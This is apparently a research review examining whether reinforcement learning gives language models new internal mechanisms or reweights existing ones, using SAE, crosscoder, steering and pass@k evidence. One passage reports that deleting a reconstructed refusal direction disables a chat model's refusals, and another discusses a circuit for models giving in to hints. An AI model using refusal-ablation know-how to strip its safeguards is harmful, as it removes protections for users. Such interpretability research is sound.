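The numbering of features in an SAE is arbitrary. If one SAE learns from the base model and another from the checkpoint at step 600, feature 4,974 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 4,974 in the other. Matching features by direction helps only when both SAEs find the same features, and large SAEs often don't, even on a single model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, cite an earlier result that only about 30% of features match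 between large SAEs trained with different random seeds. (A dictionary of just 15 features did much better in their own test, at 93%.)

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a stable dictionary. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained sparse autoencoders on a small network that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can look converged while two dictionaries agree barely more than random ones would. Two dictionaries can therefore disagree widely even when the model hasn't changed.

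One remedy is to train the SAEs in a chain, as *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) does. Each checkpoint's SAE starts from the previous one's weights, which works because a model's activations change only a little between nearby checkpoints. Each SAE feature therefore keeps its number and moves only through the new round of training. The distance it moves is used to measure how much the corresponding feature in the model changed.

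### The null step

A chain has a weakness because the SAE is retrained at every link, and training moves its features even if the model stays the same. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous release of SAEs and data, measures this drift by retraining the base model's SAE, with the same recipe, on activations from the same frozen base model. Any drift in this "null step" comes from retraining alone.

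One study compared chains of SAEs from five fine-tuning runs on a small Qwen model with a null step, in which the SAE is retrained but the model doesn't change. One run used SFT, and the other four used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, including one with shuffled labels. At layer 18, with one type of SAE, retraining accounted for 95.1% of the drift. After a correction for features that had stopped activating, the share was 91.3%, leaving less than a tenth of the drift to be explained by fine-tuning. The exact share could differ elsewhere, because only the SAE training was repeated with different seeds, not the fine-tuning. But without a null step, a chain of SAEs provides little evidence of how far a model's features moved.

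Stage-wise diffing, a method Anthropic described in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, separates the effect of new text on a model's features from the effect of new weights. It retrains a dictionary of features on either the fine-tuning text or the fine-tuned model, and tracks how the features change along each route.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Another way around the problem is to train a single SAE on activations pooled from every checkpoint, freeze it, and run each checkpoint's activations through it. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, call this Fixed-SAE Track. Each feature keeps the same direction throughout, so its average activity at step 0 and step 600 can be compared directly, without differences introduced by retraining the SAE. But the dictionary has limited room, so a feature that appears only late in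 training, and therefore contributes little to the pool, may be left out. A feature whose direction slowly turns will look like one feature fading while another grows. Du and colleagues' main dictionary also left about 52% of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained.

A crosscoder gives each checkpoint its own encoder and decoder but a common list of features. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, write it as

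$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W_{enc}^{c}\,x_c + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{dec}^{c}\,f + b_{dec}^{c}$$

where $c$ runs over the checkpoints. Feature $i$ has a separate direction in each checkpoint, and the lengths of those directions show where it matters. With two checkpoints, the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert W_{dec,i}^{c_2}\rVert}{\lVert W_{dec,i}^{c_1}\rVert + \lVert W_{dec,i}^{c_2}\rVert}$$

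is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 for one that belongs to the later checkpoint. Crosscoders can find new features when there are some to find. Bayazit and colleagues applied them to pretraining, and in a 1-billion-parameter model they found a preposition detector with 99% of its measured effect on grammar tasks at the last of three checkpoints.

Crosscoders can also make a feature look exclusive to the later model when the base model already has a weaker form of it. Their training penalises each feature by its activity times the length of its direction in every model. If a feature is weak in the base model, training can reduce this penalty by shrinking the base model's direction to zero, which makes the reconstruction only slightly worse.

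In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained their own RL and SFT models from the same base on the same data, which avoids a common flaw in such comparisons. The finished models shared most of their features with the base. SFT produced many features specific to the tuned model, while RL produced only a few. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern.

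Their account of how features change during training is less secure. They trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model at each. The SFT lists overlapped considerably. The RL lists hardly overlapped until late in training, which they interpret as continual reorganisation. But they warn in their methods section that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different features. And if RL produces very few specific features, most of its top 50 will be almost equally specific, so noise will decide which ones make the list, and we would see the same turnover even if RL had changed almost nothing.

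### A base-model dictionary on later checkpoints

Researchers can also train an SAE on only the base model and apply it, frozen, to later checkpoints. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did this for six pairs of base and chat models in *Feature Drift*. The reconstructions were 7% to 9% worse on chat models than on base models, and most of that loss came from switching to chat text rather than switching models. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly makes existing features active in new contexts.

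SAEs trained directly on the chat models still did better than the base dictionary, although they had a quarter of the training data. Galichin and colleagues also tried rebuilding the direction that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests, using base-dictionary features that are active on such requests in the chat model. With 64 features, the rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real one. Deleting the rebuilt direction disabled refusal about as well as deleting the real one, but adding it made the model refuse harmless requests only about half the time. The base features therefore capture a large part of the refusal mechanism but also miss a good deal of it.

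Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, shows how much the answer depends on the measure. After SFT on 2,000 examples, a small Gemma model's raw activations still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with those of the starting model. When a frozen SAE encoded the same activations, the similarity between the codes fell as low as 0.557. Neither figure is a good measure of how much the computation changed. Raw similarity stays high if all activations share a large common component, while an SAE feature near its threshold can switch on or off after a tiny change in the activation. Interpreting either figure requires knowing how far it falls when random noise of the same size as the SFT update is added to the starting model's weights.

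### Why reused features are easier to find

Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, and this concern applies to most of this research. An SAE trained on the base model has no direction for a feature the base model lacks, so the new feature appears as a mixture of old ones or as reconstruction error. The SAEs of Galichin and colleagues have 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions. Mixtures of that many directions can approximate many new features, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that no new features have formed.

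An SAE's reconstruction error can contain information about fine-tuning. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tests whether a detector can use a model's activations to identify documents from its fine-tuning data. Detectors performed worse when given only the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Detectors that used the part the SAE left out recovered much of the lost performance.

Labelling adds to the bias. People name a feature after the text that activates it, but they may see no pattern in that text if the feature tracks, say, the state of a long computer task. Many circuit studies also start with a circuit from the base model and measure how much of it remains, so they would miss a new circuit elsewhere.

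For these reasons, a study that reports only reused features is weaker evidence than it seems that pretrained mechanisms persist. Researchers can test whether a method detects new features by deliberately building one into a model and checking that the method finds it. Du and colleagues announce such a benchmark for Fixed-SAE Track, but their paper gives no results from it.

### Six hundred steps in a small model

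Du and colleagues applied Fixed-SAE Track mainly to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The reward required the correct answer inside a prescribed wrapper. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps up to step 600, for a total of 13 including the starting model.

Most of the change was in about ten features, and changes were larger in layers closer to the output. The largest shift at layer 27 of 28 was more than four times the largest at layer 6. RL amplified features that respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps, and suppressed features that respond to connecting phrases and to the people, objects and units in a problem. Roughly one in six of the features active at any one time had changed by the end of the run.

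About 86% of the amplification happened within the first 50 steps. Du and colleagues took no measurements between the start and step 50, so they can't tell whether most of the change was gradual, as they describe it. They also measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so they could easily have missed a feature that matters only halfway through a solution.

The paper's boldest claim is that steering recovers around 80% of RL's performance gain. Steering here means adding the directions of the amplified features to the starting model's activity at layer 27. These are the results at the best dose:

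| | Starting model | Starting model, steered | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, in the wrapper | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Right answer, in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Wrapper present | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

None of these rows gives 80%. Steering added 14.2 points to the share of right answers in the wrapper and RL added 12.5, so steering recovered more than the full gain from RL. But accuracy regardless of format barely changed. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would mean 37 right answers after RL and 33 before, a difference that chance could easily explain.

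What steering reproduces is the habit of wrapping the answer. In one example, the starting model works out correctly that the answer is 7 and gets no credit because it leaves out the wrapper. RL itself hardly improved the model's mathematics in this run, so the experiment can't show whether better mathematics would also come from old features. (Format-blind accuracy did rise when Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps.)

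In an experiment more relevant to reasoning, they removed a set of features linked to arithmetic from the RL-trained model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Yet holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the starting model recovered only about 6 points of the 34-point gain from RL. These features stay active throughout the RL-trained model's answer but fade in the starting model. This doesn't fit the simplest kind of reweighting, in which turning up the old features would be enough. Something else must keep them active at the right moments, and the experiment doesn't identify it.

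Du and colleagues also compared RL with few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a few worked examples. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that RL reached without them. On MATH-500, which is harder, they supplied only about a third of RL's gain. Prompting can't build new mechanisms, so nearly all of the gain on GSM8K was already available in the base model. The other two thirds of the gain on MATH-500 could come from existing mechanisms that a few examples fail to activate, or from something RL built.

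### Circuits before and after

Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that RL kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than SFT at the highest level of performance on the new task. At low levels of performance, RL and SFT kept similar amounts.

About a third of that gap arises because the SFT circuit is smaller, which lowers the overlap expected by chance. Relative to chance, the gap is roughly 11 points. The comparison also needs its own null step, running the head search twice on the unchanged model. If those two searches had only 75% of heads in common, RL's 68% would be close to full preservation.

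The paper is unclear about where its RL run started. The method section describes RL as continuing from the SFT model, but the plot of the training runs shows both methods starting from the complete original circuit. If RL started from the SFT model, it must have restored heads that SFT had dropped. The study supports the unqualified claim that RL disturbs circuits less than SFT only if both runs started separately from the original model.

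The most detailed evidence for reweighting comes from Gupta and colleagues, who tracked the circuit for giving in to hints across successive stages of training. Very little training was enough to activate it in chat format. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, and it gave in at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads they had identified in Llama's finished assistant undid 54% to 73% of the switched answers. On questions where an assistant model gives in, putting eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised the rate of giving in from 22% to 69% without any training. Two hundred examples are unlikely to build a circuit, and the added dialogue cannot build one because it doesn't change the weights.

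Gupta and colleagues' evidence about the RL stage comes from swapping attention patterns between checkpoints, and the controls for that swap nearly failed. In one pipeline, some randomly chosen sets of layers moved the hint's influence about as much as the chosen middle layers did. The researchers noticed that these sets all included layer 17, which contains the main writer head. They then drew 20 new random sets for each pipeline, excluding the circuit's layers, and every set moved less than 30% of the difference. This repair is reasonable, and they set the new rules before running the new controls.

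A bigger limitation is scale, because the study's largest model, at 70 billion parameters, received the smallest RL update, 45 times smaller than the one at 8 billion. RL left the influence of hints unchanged in the 70-billion-parameter model, but that is weak evidence of what a large update would do.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff and colleagues tried to reproduce the RL-trained model's performance using the base model and a small set of additions, rather than listing the differences between the two models.

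Researchers used a very small sparse autoencoder (SAE) to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds. For each kind, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activity, pushes it towards the reasoning model's next word. They then ran the two models side by side, with the base model writing the answer. Where the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they used the reasoning model's activity to select which vector to add. For the RL-trained models, they added a vector at about 5% to 12% of tokens.

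Across four models that Open-Reasoner-Zero had trained by RL directly from a base model, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model. For distilled models, the paper gives 11%. (Its table gives about 8% for the four distilled models alone, so the 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, which had SFT followed by RL.) The RL average hides a pattern in the individual results:

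| Size of the RL-trained model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |

On the harder problems, the hybrids recovered nearly everything in the two small models and about half in the two larger ones. The unrecovered half may depend on new mechanisms, or on pretrained ones that a dozen vectors are too crude to control, since larger models probably use more varied steps on hard problems. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but the headline figure of 76% overstates the recovery in the models closest to commercial size.

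The controls show that the choice of vector matters. When the kind of step was chosen at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models tested. When random directions replaced the trained vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model.

The hybrid experiment doesn't establish where the timing comes from. The RL-trained model reads every token and determines where to intervene, so the experiment doesn't test whether the base model could do this itself. Venhoff and colleagues describe the timing as a heuristic that RL teaches, and their title makes the same claim. A learned controller that calls on old skills at the right moments would be recombination, or addition if RL built the controller from new parts. Du and colleagues' starting model also seems to lack control over features it already has, since its arithmetic features are present but fade.

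Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to text the RL-trained model generated, so a vector could add a new step to the base model instead of triggering one it can already perform. The contrast with distillation is some evidence against this. The same procedure could have added new steps there too, but it mostly failed, as expected if the vectors can only trigger existing steps.

The 76% may not apply to commercial models, which are more often trained with SFT followed by RL. QwQ-32B was trained this way, and its hybrid recovered about 20%. We can't tell from these two results whether SFT, RL or the combination made the difference.

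### Does "RL-specific" mean new?

Other studies, however, isolate features that belong only to the RL-trained model. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with RL to call external tools in a fixed format. They trained 48 crosscoders, most of which reserved some features for each model. When they multiplied the activity of one feature reserved for the RL-trained model by 32, the share of prompts on which that model named a correct tool rose by 65 percentage points.

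The features reserved for the RL-trained model are "exclusive" by design, because a mask fixes the base model's direction at zero for each one, so the label doesn't show that the base model lacks them. In an ordinary crosscoder without the mask, the features weighted most towards the RL-trained model did not form a separate group. Steering 33 features in that crosscoder still gave a gain of 70 points, so the reserved features make the behaviour easier to control but aren't the only way to produce it.

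The steering was also done in the RL-trained model, which already had the skill. It shows that one feature can make that model call tools more often, but we don't know what the same steering would do in the base model. Shportko and colleagues found the best setting by searching on 40 prompts and did not repeat the search on new ones. Before any steering, the RL-trained model named a correct tool on only 19% of prompts, and replacing its activations with the crosscoders' imperfect reconstruction raised this to 50% on average. An imperfect reconstruction is unlikely to add skill, so the score seems to depend heavily on how inclined the model is to answer with a tool call.

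Shportko and colleagues found that passing the base model's activity through the crosscoders raised its score from 0% to 6.8%, but the model never produced the required format. The top features reserved for the RL-trained model respond to the markers that surround a tool call. This suggests that choosing a suitable tool draws partly on features both models share, while producing the exact format depends on features specific to the RL-trained model. The researchers don't claim that the base model wholly lacked the ability, and they note that they didn't try to draw it out with carefully designed prompts.

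"RL-specific" can therefore mean that a feature is stronger after RL, that it responds to different text, or that the base model has no such feature. Only the last would count as a new feature. To show that the base model lacks it, researchers would have to search for the direction in many contexts, including prompts designed to elicit the behaviour, and show that no combination of base features reproduces it. They would also have to add the direction to the base model and see whether later layers respond. Even if all these tests suggest the feature is new, it might only link existing concepts to an unfamiliar string of characters, such as a tool-call format.

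Shi and colleagues tested their RL-strengthened features in the base model. They chose questions that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right, and found 50 features in one model and 16 in another that RL had strengthened across five kinds of task. When they forced these features to a high level, the base models answered between 12.5% and 56% of the questions correctly. The questions are multiple choice with four or five options, so answering at random would raise accuracy from zero to between 20% and 25%. The best results clearly beat that and the weakest fall below it, so the experiment supports reuse of dormant ability on only some tasks.

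Even when RL clearly reuses an existing mechanism, that mechanism may not come from pretraining. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3 models, which have one mode that reasons at length before answering and another that answers directly. They applied RL only in the direct mode. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. This improvement shrank by 75% when they restored the original values of the eight directions per layer that best separate the two modes.

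Zhu and colleagues also scaled up the weight update. The model then began writing the marker that closes a block of reasoning, although it had never opened one. The marker appeared about 91% of the way through its answers, almost exactly where it appears in the reasoning mode. Accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with 74% for the original reasoning mode. This is some of the clearest evidence of reuse in any RL experiment, but RL reused a mode that Qwen's developers had installed in earlier post-training.

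The same doubt applies to the studies by Du and colleagues and by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, which also started from models that had already been post-trained. Such studies can show that RL preserves existing mechanisms, but not that those mechanisms date from pretraining, because earlier post-training may have created them.

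## Does longer or better-controlled reinforcement learning produce new mechanisms?

To show that RL created an ability, researchers must first show that the model lacked it, which is close to impossible for an ordinary open model. Its pretraining data runs to trillions of words, usually unpublished, so an ability that looks new may come from documents nobody has checked. The RL runs are also short, and a new mechanism might need longer to form. Some researchers therefore write the pretraining data themselves, so that they know exactly what the model has never seen. Others run RL on an existing model for much longer than usual.

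"New" can describe a behaviour, a combination or a mechanism. A new behaviour is an output that the starting model practically never produces. A new combination is a procedure built from steps that the starting model could already take individually. A new mechanism is an internal computation that the starting model lacks. Sampling enough text can reveal a new behaviour. Recognising a new combination also requires a record of the individual steps, and establishing a new mechanism requires examining the model's internals.

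### What pass@k can show about novelty

Most claims about novelty rest on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A language model gives every possible text some probability, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out. The starting model's chance $p$ of solving a problem in one sample is therefore never exactly zero, unless the sampling method discards unlikely tokens. The number of samples limits how small a $p$ we can detect. After 1,024 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 0.3%. This complicates the usual argument, which is that if RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the starting model should catch up as the number of samples $k$ grows, and if it never does, RL must have added something.

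RL can raise even such a low $p$ without building anything new. Suppose a solution takes ten steps in a row, and the starting model gets each one right with probability 0.3. The whole solution then succeeds about six times in a million, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the solution succeeds 35% of the time, and 16 attempts will nearly always include a success. A large gap between pass@1024 before RL and pass@16 after it is therefore compatible with pure reweighting of steps the starting model could already take.

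The starting model can also look better than it is. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one within 8,192 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that allowing a very large number of attempts, $k$, rewards flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by chance, and recommends values between 2 and 32. But a small $k$ can miss rare abilities, so it can't show that the starting model lacks one.

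Two results from agents, models that use tools over several turns, illustrate the difficulty. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent did better with two attempts after RL than with sixteen before it, and the paper takes this as evidence that RL taught the model something beyond what it knew. But raising the chance of success per attempt, $p$, from 0.1 to 0.6 would have the same effect, since pass@16 would be 81% before RL and pass@2 would be 84% after it. A lead that widens as the number of attempts, $k$, grows is better evidence. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the starting model led by 36.3% to 33.5% on one category of tasks with a single attempt, but the RL-trained model led by 4 points with 64 attempts. That lead is small, and it could still come from making old steps more reliable on problems where the starting model rarely completed them all.

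A base model may also fail under ordinary sampling because it begins its answers badly. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can score nearly as well as its RL-trained version if researchers choose just the first two tokens of its answer. Showing convincingly that a base model lacks a mechanism therefore requires searching over prompts and openings as well as drawing many samples.

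### A grammar with a known history

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown pretraining data by building a tiny language with 20 letters. Each letter can expand into any of one to three fixed strings of two to six letters, and each string can contract back to only one letter. The pretraining text consists of random chains of 5 to 50 moves, each expanding one letter or contracting one string. They trained a 12-layer Transformer from scratch on this text.

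In RL, the model started from a word made by expanding a target letter several times and had to write a series of contractions ending in that letter. It earned a reward of 1 if its output was in the right format and ended on the target, and 0 otherwise, whether or not the steps obeyed the grammar. The output limit was 256 tokens, which on the harder problems was too short for even the shortest series of single contractions.

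One of their examples is small enough to work by hand. It uses four rules: q expands to imr, j to gd, s to bb, and b to sqjg. The word is bbimrgdg, the target is b, and we can pretend there is room for three steps.

1. bbimrgdg → bbqgdg (imr becomes q)
2. bbqgdg → bbqjg (gd becomes j)
3. bbqjg → sqjg (bb becomes s)
4. sqjg → b

This solution takes one step too many. A *macro contraction* merges steps that depend on each other, such as going straight from bbqjg to b. A *parallel contraction* merges independent steps, such as turning imr into q and gd into j at once, which takes bbimrgdg straight to bbqjg. Either contraction shortens the solution to three steps, and using both shortens it to two. The pretraining data contains neither kind. The model could also use a *spurious* rewrite that no sequence of rules justifies, such as turning imr into s, and the reward wouldn't detect it.

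With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of the 16 easiest test problems, 3 of 16 and 1 of 16 at the next two levels, and none of the 32 at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model could solve problems at those two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Early in RL, its successful solutions used single contractions. Macros began to spread around step 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about step 12,500, and parallel contractions appeared later. Most of the macros the model used at the end of training had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it had accumulated a stock of them.

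Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which samples attempts from the same prompts, discards the failures, and trains the model to imitate the successes. RFT improved faster at first and then levelled off, while RL kept improving. The RFT model tried plenty of shortcuts, so a lack of exploration wasn't the problem, but far more of those shortcuts were spurious than under RL.

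The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. Say $n$ of the $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and some pattern appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain the pattern gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

If two of four attempts succeed, and a spurious rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the advantages of those three attempts sum to −1, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. RFT trains only on successful attempts, so it teaches the model to copy the rewrite along with the rest of the success. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. They differ because the model learns repeatedly from a small number of attempts, which in this run was only four per problem.

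The next experiment varied the pretraining data. A setting called $\rho$ multiplies the odds of a contraction wherever one is possible. With three expansions and one contraction available, the chance of a contraction is 1 in 4 at $\rho = 1$ and 4 in 7 at $\rho = 4$. A higher $\rho$ makes contractions more common and also produces longer runs of them. A control dataset separated these effects by matching the overall share of contractions at $\rho = 2$ but with fewer contractions following one another. After RL, the model pretrained on the control data developed few shortcuts and resembled the model pretrained at $\rho = 1$. The development of shortcuts therefore depended on whether pretraining had shown contractions in sequence.

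This is strong evidence for recombination at the level of written steps. RL compressed sequences that the model had seen written out in full, and it had little to compress when the pretraining data contained few such sequences. The shortcuts never appeared in the pretraining data, but the pretrained model must have produced some of them occasionally, perhaps by mistake, because GRPO can only reinforce what the model writes.

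### The same test in Qwen3-4B

In the grammar, every macro is a specific string of letters, so the model might have memorised a list of useful rewrites. To test for a more general skill, Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. A circuit might define $g_1 = B \oplus B$ and $g_2 = A \oplus g_1$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Working one gate at a time, the model first finds that $g_1 = 0$ and then that $g_2 = A$. A macro does both steps at once, reducing $A \oplus (B \oplus B)$ to $A$.

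The researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach the model what the tokens meant and how to remove one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, limiting each answer to 128 tokens. The SFT model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Every solution to a circuit over the limit used at least one valid macro.

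They then checked which simplifications the RL-trained model could apply to circuits with new variable names:

| Simplification | Required during RL | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X \wedge (Y \oplus \neg Y) \to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \vee (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

SFT demonstrated none of the four simplifications. The 7 successes out of 9 rule out memorised strings and show that the skill extends to a closely related case. It doesn't extend to the last simplification, which works on a different principle because no part of the expression has a constant value.

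However, this result comes from a comparison with the SFT model, not with Qwen3-4B as released. Qwen3-4B had almost certainly seen these identities in pretraining. Disguising the gates blocks that knowledge only until SFT teaches the model what the tokens mean, and the same SFT trained it to write out every gate separately. RL may have removed a habit that SFT had just taught, and the SFT model's 1,024 failures don't show whether it did. The grammar experiment avoids this weakness because the grammar model had no earlier training in which to learn the shortcuts.

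### An experiment that found no new strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to do arithmetic with 11 numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and wrote the numbers as arbitrary symbols. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a list of operations to a known number. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and must find the starting number.

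SFT taught the model one or both of two strategies. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation. Backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which suits inversion. SFT used problems of 2 to 5 steps, and RL then used problems of 6 to 9. These are the percentages of 6-to-9-step problems that each model solved in one attempt:

| Strategies taught | Problem type | Before RL | After RL |
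|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3 | 97.1 |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1 | 94.1 |

The model that started with both strategies chose between them at random before RL, and within about 40 steps it learned to match the strategy to the problem (*selection*). Accuracy then kept rising as the model carried out each strategy more reliably (*improvement*). A model that started with only one strategy never acquired the other.

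Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If SFT had included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If SFT had included only single problems, RL produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts. They note that this conflicts with an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which RL taught a model to combine skills it already had.

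The two failures in the table are close to 9%, the score for guessing one of 11 symbols. Most of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so GRPO was rewarding whatever reasoning came before them. Working backwards is a standard method in school algebra, and Qwen2.5's pretraining data must have included thousands of examples of it before SFT trained the model to work only forwards. RL therefore failed even to bring back a strategy that the model had very likely learned in pretraining. That looks more like a failure of exploration than a general inability of RL to produce new strategies.

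### Watching individual moves in chess

Sampling from a model gives only a rough idea of what it might do. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, chose chess because each position has few enough legal moves that they could measure the probability of every one. They pretrained models on human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran GRPO on puzzles. They calculated each move's probability by averaging over 128 sampled pieces of reasoning per position.

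They first asked whether RL merely sharpens the SFT model's preferences. Uniform sharpening means raising every probability to the same power and rescaling:

$$\pi_{RL}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{SFT}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}$$

where $a$ is a move and $s$ a position. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. The order of the moves stays the same. After 750 steps, the best single exponent was 1.35, and it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two models' move probabilities. The analysis covers one model of 50 million parameters.

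Shen and colleagues then sorted positions by what happened to the correct move. On easy puzzles, it was usually among the SFT model's top three already, and RL made it more likely. On hard puzzles, RL more often raised the correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, which the researchers call tail discovery, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured. These effects help explain why RL raised accuracy on a single attempt but barely changed pass@16 in the larger models.

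Reweighting is a broader idea than uniform sharpening, so it could still be right even though uniform sharpening fails. RL can make some reasoning more common and other reasoning rarer, and the correct move will become more likely than the alternatives if the reasoning that leads to it becomes more common. The written reasoning did change in that way, with the model mentioning the correct move more often and choosing better among the moves it had considered. The model also considered more alternatives, but it didn't look further ahead. The 5% threshold also counts moves that the model could already find by repeated sampling, since a move with a 4% probability has nearly an even chance of appearing within 16 attempts. Tail discovery in this sense shows that RL promotes rare choices, but those choices may not require a new way of evaluating a position.

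### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new strategy. Abdulsalam and colleagues count merging two old steps into one as a new strategy, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues count extending two-part chains to five-part chains as an improvement of an old one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also sort answers only into forward and backward reasoning, so they could have missed a shortcut within either.

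Their results on training data agree better than their conclusions do. The grammar model needed sequences of contractions in pretraining before it could develop shortcuts, just as the arithmetic model needed two-part chains in SFT before it could learn longer ones. In both, RL extended a structure that earlier training had seeded and got little out of the separate parts. (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found something similar.)

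The tasks also put different pressure on the models. The token limits in the grammar and circuit tasks made slow solutions fail, so a shortcut brought an immediate reward, and a model could find one by changing a single line in an otherwise familiar solution. The forward-only arithmetic model had a strong incentive to learn backward reasoning, but it would have had to change nearly every line at once.

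The number of training steps may matter most. The arithmetic runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps. Steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, but if the grammar run had stopped at 1,000, the researchers would have seen only single contractions getting stronger, and might well have concluded that RL never produces new mechanisms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also set the penalty for drifting from the starting model at 0.05, fifty times the value in the grammar and chess runs. They tried doubling it but not lowering it. They trained only a small rank-64 add-on to the weights, but that limit is unlikely to explain the result, given how much Cai and colleagues recovered with rank-1 changes.

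No experiment has varied these factors one at a time on the same task. For now, the grammar result shows that RL can produce new combinations under favourable conditions, and the arithmetic result shows that it doesn't always do so, even when they would help.

### Longer runs on language models

The best-known long runs come from NVIDIA. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours in eight consecutive runs.

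Long runs tend to stall because the model's answers become too uniform, which leaves GRPO with little to compare, and because the penalty for drifting from the reference model grows until it blocks further progress. When scores fell or levelled off, the NVIDIA team replaced the reference model with a copy of the current model and reset the optimiser's state, and training improved again. The penalty then applied only to drift from a recent version of the model, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run.

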